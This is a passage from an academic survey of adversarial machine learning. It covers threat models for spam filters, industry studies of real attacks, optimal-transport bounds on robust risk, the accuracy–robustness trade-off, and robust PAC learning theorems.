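| Goal | The violation and its specificity, as a quantity to optimise | Maximise the share of spam delivered (indiscriminate, integrity) |
| Knowledge (i) | Training data | Makes no difference, given (iv) |
| Knowledge (ii) | Features | Known: which words the filter looks for |
| Knowledge (iii) | Learning algorithm and type of decision rule | Decision rule known to be linear |
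| Knowledge (iv) | The decision rule itself, with its parameters | Known: every weight and the threshold |
| Knowledge (v) | Feedback from the classifier | Makes no difference, given (iv) |
| Capability (i) | Causative or exploratory influence | Exploratory |
| Capability (ii) | Effect on how frequent each class is | None |
| Capability (iii) | Which examples the attacker controls, and how many | Every spam message, no legitimate mail |
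| Capability (iv) | Which features the attacker can change, and how far | Any word, up to n_max words per message |

The spammer modifies every message, making the n_max word changes that lower its score most. Suppose the filter checks only whether a word is present, with weights of 1.5 for "cheap", 1.2 for "pills", 0.8 for "click", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda", and blocks anything that scores above 1. A message with the first three words scores 3.5. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, misspelling those that raise the score and inserting those that lower it. Inserting "meeting" lowers the score to 1.5, which is still too high. Misspelling "cheap" then lowers it to 0, so the filter blocks this message if n_max is 1 and delivers it if n_max is 2.

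Biggio and colleagues improve on the 2010 paper mostly in the details. They split knowledge into parts that an attacker can have or lack separately, and they express capability as numbers, so a designer can raise n_max step by step and watch how quickly the filter gets worse. Two teams that describe their attackers this way can also see at once whether their results are comparable.

Many researchers did not describe attackers this precisely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed papers from the four leading computer security conferences and found that "white-box" and "black-box", the usual terms for an attacker with full or little knowledge, meant different things in different papers. For example, a white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another. One black-box attacker has no access to similar data, while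 another owns ready-made classifiers for the same task. A paper could state each of these differences in one line by using the five knowledge components.

The form gives less guidance on the fourth capability component, which covers what changes are possible. Biggio and colleagues leave the constraints to the designer, who has to know, for example, which features are correlated and therefore cannot change independently. They offer no way to check that the list is complete. In the spam example, the limit n_max counts all changes equally, although inserting "meeting" at the bottom of an advertisement does the spammer no harm, whereas misspelling the product's name may reduce sales. The calculation also works on lists of features, without requiring anyone to write an email that has those features and still makes a customer want to buy.

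Their other two examples rest on similar judgements. For a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint, they assumed that an impostor can make a perfect copy of either one, with the same matching score as the original. This meant they didn't have to make any fakes, but they admit that the assumption may be too pessimistic. For a network intrusion detector that counts how often each byte occurs in a packet, they let the attacker supply up to half of the training data, because they considered control over a majority unrealistic. They also assumed that the attacker could plant harmless packets with exactly the features of harmful ones. They had a good argument for this, since shuffling the bytes of a packet destroys its effect but leaves the counts unchanged. However, they needed knowledge of networks to make that argument and could not have derived it from the form.

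### What practitioners and attackers do

Assuming that a spammer knows every weight of the filter is convenient, and several groups have tried to find out whether such attackers exist. Kathrin Grosse presented two studies on this question at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar.

For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and three colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, all from companies with fewer than 200 employees. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their classifiers. One said that an image-upload feature could in principle let people poison the training data, but that the company had not observed much of this and so was not really concerned. Another had seen many deliberate circumventions by "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes". Many of the interviewees also talked about whole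 workflows, sometimes with several models, whereas research usually studies one model in isolation.

For the second study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said their AI systems had been circumvented, but only five of them described attacks on learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave descriptions too vague to classify.

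Three of the five were cases of evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. These labellers fit the 2014 form easily. They carried out a causative attack on availability, had complete control over the labels they handled, and needed no knowledge of the algorithm.

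Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said that outsiders could not reach the inputs, that the attack made no sense in their application, or that nobody would bother to try it. Both studies rely on what practitioners noticed and were willing to report. A completely successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary input, so the counts are probably too low by an unknown amount.

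Participants from industry kept telling the researchers at Dagstuhl that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom were there, followed this up by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Then they obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, pages that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system had returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found low-effort tricks that phishers have used for decades.

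This evidence is useful but incomplete. The 9,000 pages were those close to the decision boundary, which the company had set aside for experts to check. A well-made gradient attack aims to make the system confidently accept a page it should reject, and that page would not have been in this set. On their poster, the authors call the search for such evidence a "probatio diabolica", a Latin legal term for a proof that is nearly impossible to give. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

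Their other two cases concern the obstacles an attacker faces. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The top layers stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the response is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer may not be able to tell what caused it, so knowledge component (v) of the 2014 form is close to empty. The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was nearly twice as good by the usual measure, which counts queries, but an attacker in a hurry would prefer the third-placed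 team's.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should describe the whole system and include the attacker's costs, above all working time. Neither of the earlier models does this fully. The cost function in the 2010 games depends on inputs and labels and has no separate term for the labour of producing an attack. The 2014 model limits what the attacker can do but assigns no cost to anything within that limit.

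*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners to measure how often the standard assumptions about access hold. Only 4.1% reported that a third party had access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker with full knowledge needs. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. For poisoning, 13 of 16 published papers in an earlier review had assumed that the attacker alters 10 to 30% of the training data. In the survey, the share of data from public sources was usually either large or zero, and rarely fell in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six of the attacks they studied are possible in practice, but that researchers' assumptions are often too generous to the attacker. The survey covers only public access, so it would not capture insiders such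 as the resentful labellers.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion but adds less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because most of the evidence still comes from a handful of investigations, most of them from 2021 to 2023. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from the same public database and finds that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, while the literature often concentrates on attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can neither see the gradients nor query the system, and because the features constrain one another. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the absence of real cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths*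 (2026), on incidents with AI agents, states that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a model, and it also relies on Apruzzese, Grosse and their co-authors.

The practitioners' lack of concern is also poor evidence that the attacks pose no threat. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a security background were more likely to be concerned about such attacks, but found no significant link between a machine learning background and concern. They had only 12 participants, so the second result means little. But the survey of 139 also found more concern among people who knew more about the subject. Some of those who see no threat may not know what to look for.

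### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Most of this criticism is that the attackers in research papers know and can do too much. Barreno and colleagues had already addressed this in 2010. They thought their assumptions were accurate in most cases, but preferred to err by overestimating the attacker, as is usual in computer security.

There are good reasons for that practice. If a filter withstands a spammer who knows all its weights, it also withstands one who can make the same changes but has to guess. Secrets also leak, and a defence that depends on them then fails. Biggio and colleagues contrast this "security by obscurity" with "security by design", which does not rely on the attacker's ignorance of important details. Attackers also change their methods. A survey of incidents from 2022 shows what was easiest then, and criminals who now get by with misspelled words will look for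 something better once filters can handle those. *Beyond Predictable Paths* accepts that attacks optimised against a model are rare but still recommends preparing for them, because they could do a lot of damage.

Gradients may also matter less than the argument about them suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the criticism by arguing that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. If this search finds similar changes more slowly, as the paper assumes, then computing gradients only lets a researcher find sooner what a patient attacker would find eventually.

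Barreno and colleagues themselves warn, however, that making a classifier more robust against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average, so a designer who prepares for an attacker who never comes accepts more errors in ordinary use. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence is still valuable if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. The 2014 form can describe these attackers equally well. At the 2022 seminar, whose report Biggio and colleagues edited, Pavel Laskov presented a "myopic" attacker for 5G mobile networks. This attacker has complete control over some phones but almost no view of the network, and sees only changes in the signals that come back, never the output of a classifier.

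The argument from caution also depends on the stronger attacker being able to do everything the weaker one can. Much research gives the attacker complete knowledge of an image classifier but lets it change each pixel only by a tiny amount. The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied had no such knowledge, but they could redesign the whole web page. A classifier that withstands the first attacker may fail against the second, even though the first knows more.

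## The best possible classifier when inputs are manipulated

The Bayes rule is guaranteed to have the lowest possible error only if the classifier receives the same x that the source produced. If an attacker can alter x before it reaches the classifier, the designer needs a new definition of error, even with complete knowledge of the distribution. The rule that minimises this new error may differ from the Bayes rule.

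### Perturbation sets and robust risk

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) describes the attacker by a perturbation set N(x), which contains every input the attacker can turn x into. For the spammer, N(x) contains every message that can be made from x by changing up to n_max words. In image recognition, N(x) usually contains every image within some distance r of x. Bhagoji and colleagues use the same sets for both classes, but spammers disguise only spam, so spam filtering requires sets N_y(x) that also depend on the class y.

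The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that the attacker can make it err on a random input:

R(h) = E[ max over x′ in N_y(x) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the attacker cannot change x, N_y(x) contains only x, and R(h) is the ordinary risk.

The label y belongs to the original input. This suits spam, because an advertisement is still an advertisement after its sender changes the spelling. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, contrast this definition with one that compares the classifier's answer with the true class of the altered input. The two definitions can give different results when the attacker can make large changes. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 until everybody reads it as a 7, a classifier that answers "7" is wrong under the first definition but right under the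 second.

Pydi and Jog also prove that an attacker who can move each input by at most r can raise the risk exactly as much as one who can replace each class's distribution with any other reachable by moving probability no further than r. Robust risk is therefore the highest ordinary risk over a set of distributions p_ts(X | Y), whereas the stationarity assumption allows only one distribution.

### The spam filter under attack

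In the earlier example, legitimate scores follow N(−2, 1) and malicious ones follow N(+2, 1). If spammers can lower the score of any message they send by up to 1, a filter with the Bayes threshold of 0 misses 15.9% of spam and still blocks 2.3% of legitimate mail. Its error under attack is the average of the two, 9.1%.

The designer can do better by assuming that every spammer uses the full allowance. Malicious scores then follow N(1, 1), and the point halfway between the means is −0.5. With this threshold, both kinds of error have probability 6.7% under attack. No rule can do better, because spammers can always lower every score by exactly 1, and the Bayes error for N(−2, 1) and N(1, 1) is 6.7%. In this example, the best robust rule is the Bayes rule for manipulated data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses more general formulas to suggest that practitioners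 do normal training on manipulated data.

When nobody attacks, the new threshold blocks 6.7% of legitimate mail and misses 0.6% of spam, so the error rises from 2.3% to 3.7%. Of the two thresholds, 0 is better overall unless spammers disguise more than about 37% of their messages.

The answer changes again if the attacker can move both classes, as researchers usually assume for images.

| Threshold | No attack | Spam moved by up to 1 | Both classes moved by up to 1 |
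|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 3.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |

When the attacker can move both classes, the threshold 0 is optimal again. Pydi and Jog prove that for two equally frequent normal distributions with the same variance, the halfway point remains the best threshold if r is less than half the distance between the means. At r = 2 in the example, the attacker can make the two classes look identical, and the best achievable error is 50%, which a filter can reach by blocking everything. At r = 3, keeping the threshold at 0 would raise the error to 84%.

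Equal variances are an unusually simple case. A network monitor might instead reduce traffic to one number, where normal traffic follows N(0, 1) and malicious traffic is more spread out, following N(0, 4). If both are equally frequent, the Bayes rule raises an alarm for anything more than 1.36 from 0 and has an error of 33.9%. If an attacker can move any value by up to 0.5, the error of the Bayes rule rises to 51.9%, which is worse than guessing. By Pydi and Jog's theorem for unequal variances, the best alarm limit under this attack is almost 1 higher, at 2.35, with an error of 45.5% under attack and 38.9% without one.

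### A formula for the lowest robust error

A small example helps to explain the general formula for the lowest robust error. Three legitimate emails score −3, −1 and 1, and three malicious ones score 0, 2.5 and 5. No two scores are equal, so without an attacker some rule classifies all six correctly. If an attacker can move any score by up to 1, it can give the legitimate email at −1 and the malicious one at 0 the same score, and the filter must then get one of them wrong. The same is true of the emails at 1 and 2.5. The two pairs have no email in common, so every filter makes at least two errors out of six, and a threshold of 0.5 achieves this minimum.

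Bhagoji and colleagues extend this argument to whole distributions by means of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Every way of moving the legitimate distribution onto the malicious one pairs up their probability. A pair costs nothing if the attacker can make its two points identical, and 1 otherwise. When the attacker can move any point by up to r, a pair costs 1 exactly when its points are more than 2r apart. Let D_r be the lowest possible average cost. For two equally frequent classes, the lowest robust risk is

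R*_r = ½ (1 − D_r)

The zero-cost pairs imply that no classifier can have a lower error. Proving that some classifier reaches this limit is harder. For finitely many points, the proof amounts to a classical theorem about matchings. Pydi and Jog obtained the same formula with a shorter proof.

If r = 0, a pair has zero cost only if its two points are identical. D_0 is then the total variation distance, which equals 1 minus the area shared by the two density curves. The formula gives half the shared area, which is the classical Bayes error. In the spam example, the curves share 4.6% of their area, so the error is 2.3%. If r = 1, D_r is 68.3%, and the formula gives the 15.9% in the table. If only spam can move, by up to 1, pairs have zero cost up to a distance of 1. The lowest average cost is then 86.6%, and the formula gives 6.7% again.

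The formula depends only on distances between examples, so researchers can also apply it to real data. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three standard collections and compared the lowest possible error with the error of networks trained to resist attacks. The networks' error was higher, and the gap widened as the attacker was allowed to change the images more. However, the limit applies to the sampled images and could be too low for the distribution they came from.

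### Why the existence of a best classifier needed proof

Without an attacker, the designer can construct the best classifier one point at a time. Under attack, whether the classifier errs on x depends on the labels it assigns throughout N(x), and changing the label of one point can affect errors on every input from which the attacker can reach that point. The designer therefore has to compare whole regions, and a best classifier might not exist. The robust risks of a sequence of classifiers might approach a limit that no classifier attains, much as 1/n approaches 0 without reaching it.

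Robust risk is also not always well defined. Its definition uses the probability of the set of all inputs that the attacker can push into a given region, and this set can lack a well-defined probability even when the region itself has one.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, dealt with both problems for two classes and an attacker who can move any input by up to r. They restricted attention to a family of regions that enlargement never leads out of, so that robust risk is always defined. They also assumed that at least one class has a density, as normal distributions do. Their proof has three steps:

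1. Choose a sequence of regions whose robust risks approach the lowest possible value.
2. Pick out a subsequence for which the enlarged regions converge.
3. Show that the limiting region has a robust risk no higher than that value.

In this proof, the second step was hard and the third was routine, the reverse of most proofs of this type. The result is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, the counterpart of the Bayes rule.

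Awasthi and colleagues also showed that the designer can always choose an optimal classifier whose region for a given class has no thin slivers, meaning that every point of the region lies in a ball of radius r that is entirely inside it. Slivers are useless because the attacker can push any input out of them.

Bhagoji and colleagues had already stated in 2019 that some classifier attains the minimum in their formula. Awasthi and colleagues still treated the existence of such a classifier as an open question and described the earlier work as a source of lower bounds. The subject is easy to get wrong, and their own conference paper contained two errors in its theorem statements. The extended version corrects these errors but leaves existence open for some other kinds of manipulation, such as small rotations.

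The best classifier may not be unique, and this affects training. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so training algorithms minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that, under a reasonable assumption about the data, minimising a convex surrogate is guaranteed to minimise robust risk only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines this to mean that any region lying between two optimal regions is also optimal. The spam example violates this condition at r = 3. Blocking everything and blocking nothing are both optimal, with an error of 50%, but the threshold 0, which lies between them, has an error of 84%.

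With three classes, the best classifier may have to choose at random. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker can move inputs from all three classes to the same point. Every optimal classifier must give the three classes equal probability there, and the lowest robust risk is 2/3. If one class lies even slightly further away, the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A tiny error about where the data lie can therefore double or halve the calculated risk.

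### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the spam example, protecting against disguised messages lowers accuracy on ordinary mail by 1.4 percentage points. Researchers have disagreed about whether protecting image classifiers must also lower their accuracy on ordinary images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which the conflict is severe. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from N(ηy, 1), where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the average of the weak features has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

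An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can turn N(η, 1) into N(−η, 1), so the weak features now indicate the wrong class. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

To do better than 95% on ordinary data, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. Suppose it is 99% accurate. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these. These inputs look exactly like inputs whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the attacker has reversed. The classifier therefore follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of those attacked inputs too, and misclassifies them, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, an error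 rate of δ on ordinary data limits accuracy under attack to at most 19δ. More training data would not help, because the argument applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that for two classes with normal distributions and the same covariance, one classifier is best against attackers of every strength if the attacker's limits have the same shape as the spread of the data. When the shapes differ, the best classifier can change with the attacker's strength. For example, an attacker who can shift each feature by up to a fixed amount can make features useless if their class means are close together, although those features help when nobody interferes.

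Dobriban and colleagues showed in 2023 that unequal class frequencies can have a similar effect. If 90% of mail is spam, the best threshold in the spam example is −0.55 without an attack and −1.10 when the attacker can move both classes by 1.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors, even when an attacker moves inputs by less than r, because a moved input is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between classes in four image collections, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

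| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Training images of different classes were all more than twice the attack size apart, once a few duplicate or very noisy images were left out. Test images were also far from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

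They acknowledged that they had measured samples, while their theorem concerns distributions. This limitation matters because a sample from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples per class, any two examples from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack shifts features by only 0.06. The classes in the sample are widely separated, yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new data. Separation in a sample shows that some classifier handles the collected images perfectly, but not that it would handle new ones.

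Pydi and Jog's calculations suggest the same. For two classes of CIFAR-10, they found a lowest robust error of 0 on the collected images, even for attacks several times the usual size, but warned that the error may be higher on the true distributions. When they replaced each image with a broad distribution of noisy copies, the lowest error rose to at least 25% for an attack size at which it had been 0. The result depends heavily on how images are distributed between the collected ones, which nobody has measured.

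Trained networks still lose accuracy when they are made robust. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones. Their most robust network correctly classified 84.7% and 52.3%, respectively. They attributed the loss to training methods, because robust networks did far better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

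Some of the disagreement comes from using "robustness" to mean different things. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates robustness, meaning that a disturbance leaves the answer unchanged, from accuracy on disturbed inputs. If a disturbance changes most answers, higher ordinary accuracy can mean lower accuracy on disturbed inputs, because changing a wrong answer may correct it. This does not apply when an attacker chooses each change, because the attacker would not disturb inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

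Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) give the most general account so far in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They use two quantities to bound how far a classifier's robust risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes risk. The first is the classifier's excess risk without an attack, and the second is the probability that an input lies close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to change the answer. The robust excess is at most their sum and at least half of it. For the threshold 0 with both classes moving by 1, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 15.7%, so the robust excess must lie between 7.9% and 15.7%, and its actual value is 13.6%.

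A designer can therefore reduce robust risk by giving up a little ordinary accuracy to keep the boundary short or move it to where there are few inputs. Zhang and colleagues work out the best possible trade-off between the two risks for a broad family of distributions in which the class probabilities change smoothly. For some attack sizes, no learning method can have the best possible guarantees for both ordinary and robust risk. Some of the risk added by an attack remains even when the designer knows the distribution exactly. If many inputs are nearly equally likely to belong to either class, this added risk can shrink more slowly than the size of the attack, so even very small manipulations can do noticeable damage. These are worst-case results for the whole family, and a particular collection of photographs may be much easier to classify robustly.

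## Learning guarantees when test inputs are manipulated

In the calculations above, the designer knew the distribution of the data. A designer who has only a sample relies on the classical theorem that finite VC dimension is enough for learning. That result still holds under evasion, but choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data can fail completely.

### Robust PAC learning

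Robust PAC learning keeps most of the classical framework. The learner receives m independent, unaltered examples from an unknown distribution and outputs a classifier. An attacker may then replace each new input x with any member of its perturbation set N(x). The learner knows these sets in advance. A class is robustly learnable if some sample size is enough, for every distribution, to bring the classifier's robust risk within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption.

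The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM, which chooses the classifier that the attacker can fool on the fewest training examples. Adversarial training, the most common way of making neural networks robust, approximates robust ERM by generating manipulated versions of the training images and training the network on them.

Classical ERM works because finite VC dimension keeps the training error of every classifier in the class close to its true error. Robust ERM would need training robust error to be close to true robust error in the same way, which depends on a different VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of examples for which every pattern of attacker successes and failures occurs under some classifier in the class. If it is finite, robust ERM works. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and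 Srebro, 2019) showed that it can be infinite for a class whose ordinary VC dimension is 1.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

The construction can be pictured as a class of spam filters and a set of spam messages whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each filter blocks everything except a few loopholes, which are disguised versions of some of these messages. For every selection of messages, one filter has a loophole near each selected message and none near the others. No two filters share a loophole.

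This class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in every possible way, it would need one filter that delivers both and another that delivers only the first. The first point would then be a loophole in two filters, which the construction rules out. But the attacker's successes can form any pattern, because for any set of messages, there is a filter that the attacker can get exactly those messages past. The training data don't reveal these failures, since every filter blocks all the original messages.

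A proper learner must output a filter from the class. Suppose there are 300 messages, and the class contains only the filters with loopholes near exactly 100 of them. Spammers use 200 of the messages, all equally often. One filter has all its loopholes near the 100 unused messages, so its robust risk is zero. The learner sees 100 examples. At best, these are all different messages, and the learner can pick a filter with no loopholes near them. The filter's loopholes are then near 100 of the 200 unseen messages. Spammers use half of those 200, but the examples don't show which half. On average, 50 loopholes are near messages in use, so the robust risk is 50/200, or 25%.

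The same argument works for m examples and 3m messages. Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for all m into one class, which still has VC dimension 1. For this class, whatever the sample size and proper learner, there is a realizable distribution on which the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

This failure requires an attacker with an unlimited number of possible manipulations. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved in 2022 that robust ERM works if no perturbation set contains more than k inputs, with a sample size roughly proportional to d log k, where d is the VC dimension of the class. A spammer who can add or remove up to five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has about 8 × 10¹⁷ options, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 41. Proper learning against such an attacker may need many more examples, but it remains possible.

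An improper learner may return a classifier from outside the class. In the example with 300 messages, it could return the majority vote of any three different filters. No two filters share a loophole, so at least two of the three block every message, and the majority vote has no loopholes.

### Learning by vote

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and all perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, their learner works as follows:

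1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to d. This produces a pool of classifiers.
2. List every allowed manipulation of every training input. Where the whole pool treats several of them alike, keep only one, so that the list becomes finite.
3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly picks a classifier from the pool that does well on the inputs earlier picks got wrong. Continue until at least 5/9 of the picks are right on each input in the list.
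4. Thin out the picks to a small number whose majority vote is still right on the whole list.

No allowed manipulation of a training input fools the final vote. The vote also depends on only a few training examples, the ones that produced the remaining classifiers. The other examples were not used directly to build it, so they serve much like test data, and its success on them is evidence that it will succeed on new inputs.

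The number of classifiers left in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers that inputs can split in every possible way. The 2019 bound on the sample size is proportional to

(d × d* / ε) × log(d × d* / ε) + log(1/δ) / ε

For linear classifiers, d* is roughly proportional to d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the bound is exponential in the VC dimension. For d = 10, d × d* can reach 20,470, where the classical bound has 10. The learner also has to run robust ERM about m^d times. Montasser and colleagues conceded that the learner might not be practical. They asked whether the sample size could grow linearly with d instead, and suggested that researchers look at bagging.

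### Bagging robust classifiers

Bagging trains the same algorithm many times on random samples drawn from the training data, and the resulting classifiers vote. In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging robust ERM gives the linear dependence. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Choose a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and run robust ERM on them. Repeat this about d* + log(1/δ) times.
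2. Return the majority vote.

In the realizable setting, its robust risk is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

A single run of robust ERM fails because the attacker can search for manipulations that fool the one classifier it returns. To fool a vote, the attacker needs a manipulation that fools half of the classifiers. If the attacker had to choose a manipulation for each possible input before anyone drew the sample, each input would have only one manipulated version, and robust learning would reduce to ordinary learning with a class of VC dimension at most d. Classical results then imply that on most inputs, the chosen manipulation fools only a small share of the classifiers that robust ERM might return on different samples. This still holds if the attacker chooses the manipulation that fools the largest share, because that choice depends on the whole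 range of possible samples and not on the one drawn. Therefore, on most inputs, no manipulation fools half of the classifiers.

The learner has only one sample, so it approximates the range of possible samples by resampling its own data with replacement. When it draws m − 1 times from m examples, each example has more than a one-in-three chance of being left out. Testing the classifiers trained without a given example on that example shows how the vote would handle a new one.

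Montasser also proved that, for some classes, a learner that can access the class only through robust ERM and runs it fewer than d* times can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, three runs of ordinary ERM are enough for an optimal learner.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser combined bagging with an earlier reduction, and the resulting bound contains extra logarithmic factors.

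### The September theorem

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri removed those factors in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Working independently of Montasser, they used a different variant, binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2. The exact form of binomial bagging runs robust ERM on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples and has the resulting classifiers vote.

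The main step in the realizable setting is a short counting argument. For each of the m examples, the learner trains on the other m − 1, and the attacker then manipulates the one left out. Let q be the number of times the attacker succeeds, and fix one successful manipulation for each of these q examples.

1. Take one of the q examples. Its manipulation fools at least half of the classifiers from subsets that do not contain the example. Those subsets are half of all subsets, so it fools at least a quarter of all classifiers.
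2. On average, therefore, a classifier falls for at least q/4 of the q manipulations. This is only possible if at least 1/16 of the classifiers fall for q/5 or more.
3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, for q ≥ d ≥ 1. So at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets must lead to one and the same pattern, with at least q/5 errors.
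4. If a subset contains an example, no manipulation of that example fools the resulting classifier, because in the realizable setting robust ERM makes no robust errors on its own training data. All the subsets behind the common pattern must therefore lack the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do.
5. It follows that 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q, and the right side only as a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, so q must be smaller. In general, q is at most 60d.

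The attacker therefore succeeds on at most 60d of the left-out examples, however large the sample is. A new email is like a left-out example, so the expected robust risk after training on m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). For a class of VC dimension 1, about 6,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. The bound does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets, which can also differ between classes, as they do for spam. Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this bound on the expected risk into one that holds with probability 1 − δ by again using a vote, among classifiers trained on initial segments of the data.

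In the agnostic setting, the attacker may be able to fool robust ERM even on its own training examples, and a plain majority vote is too crude. The learner instead uses the share of votes for "malicious" as a score, and chooses the threshold that works best on a third of the data that it has held back. Let R* be the lowest robust risk in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the learned classifier is at most

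R* + C × ( √(R* (d + ln(1/δ)) / m) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. In the realizable setting R* is zero, and a sample proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough. In the agnostic setting, the sample is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Ordinary PAC learning needs samples of the same order. No learner can improve on them by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because one possible attacker is the one who cannot change anything.

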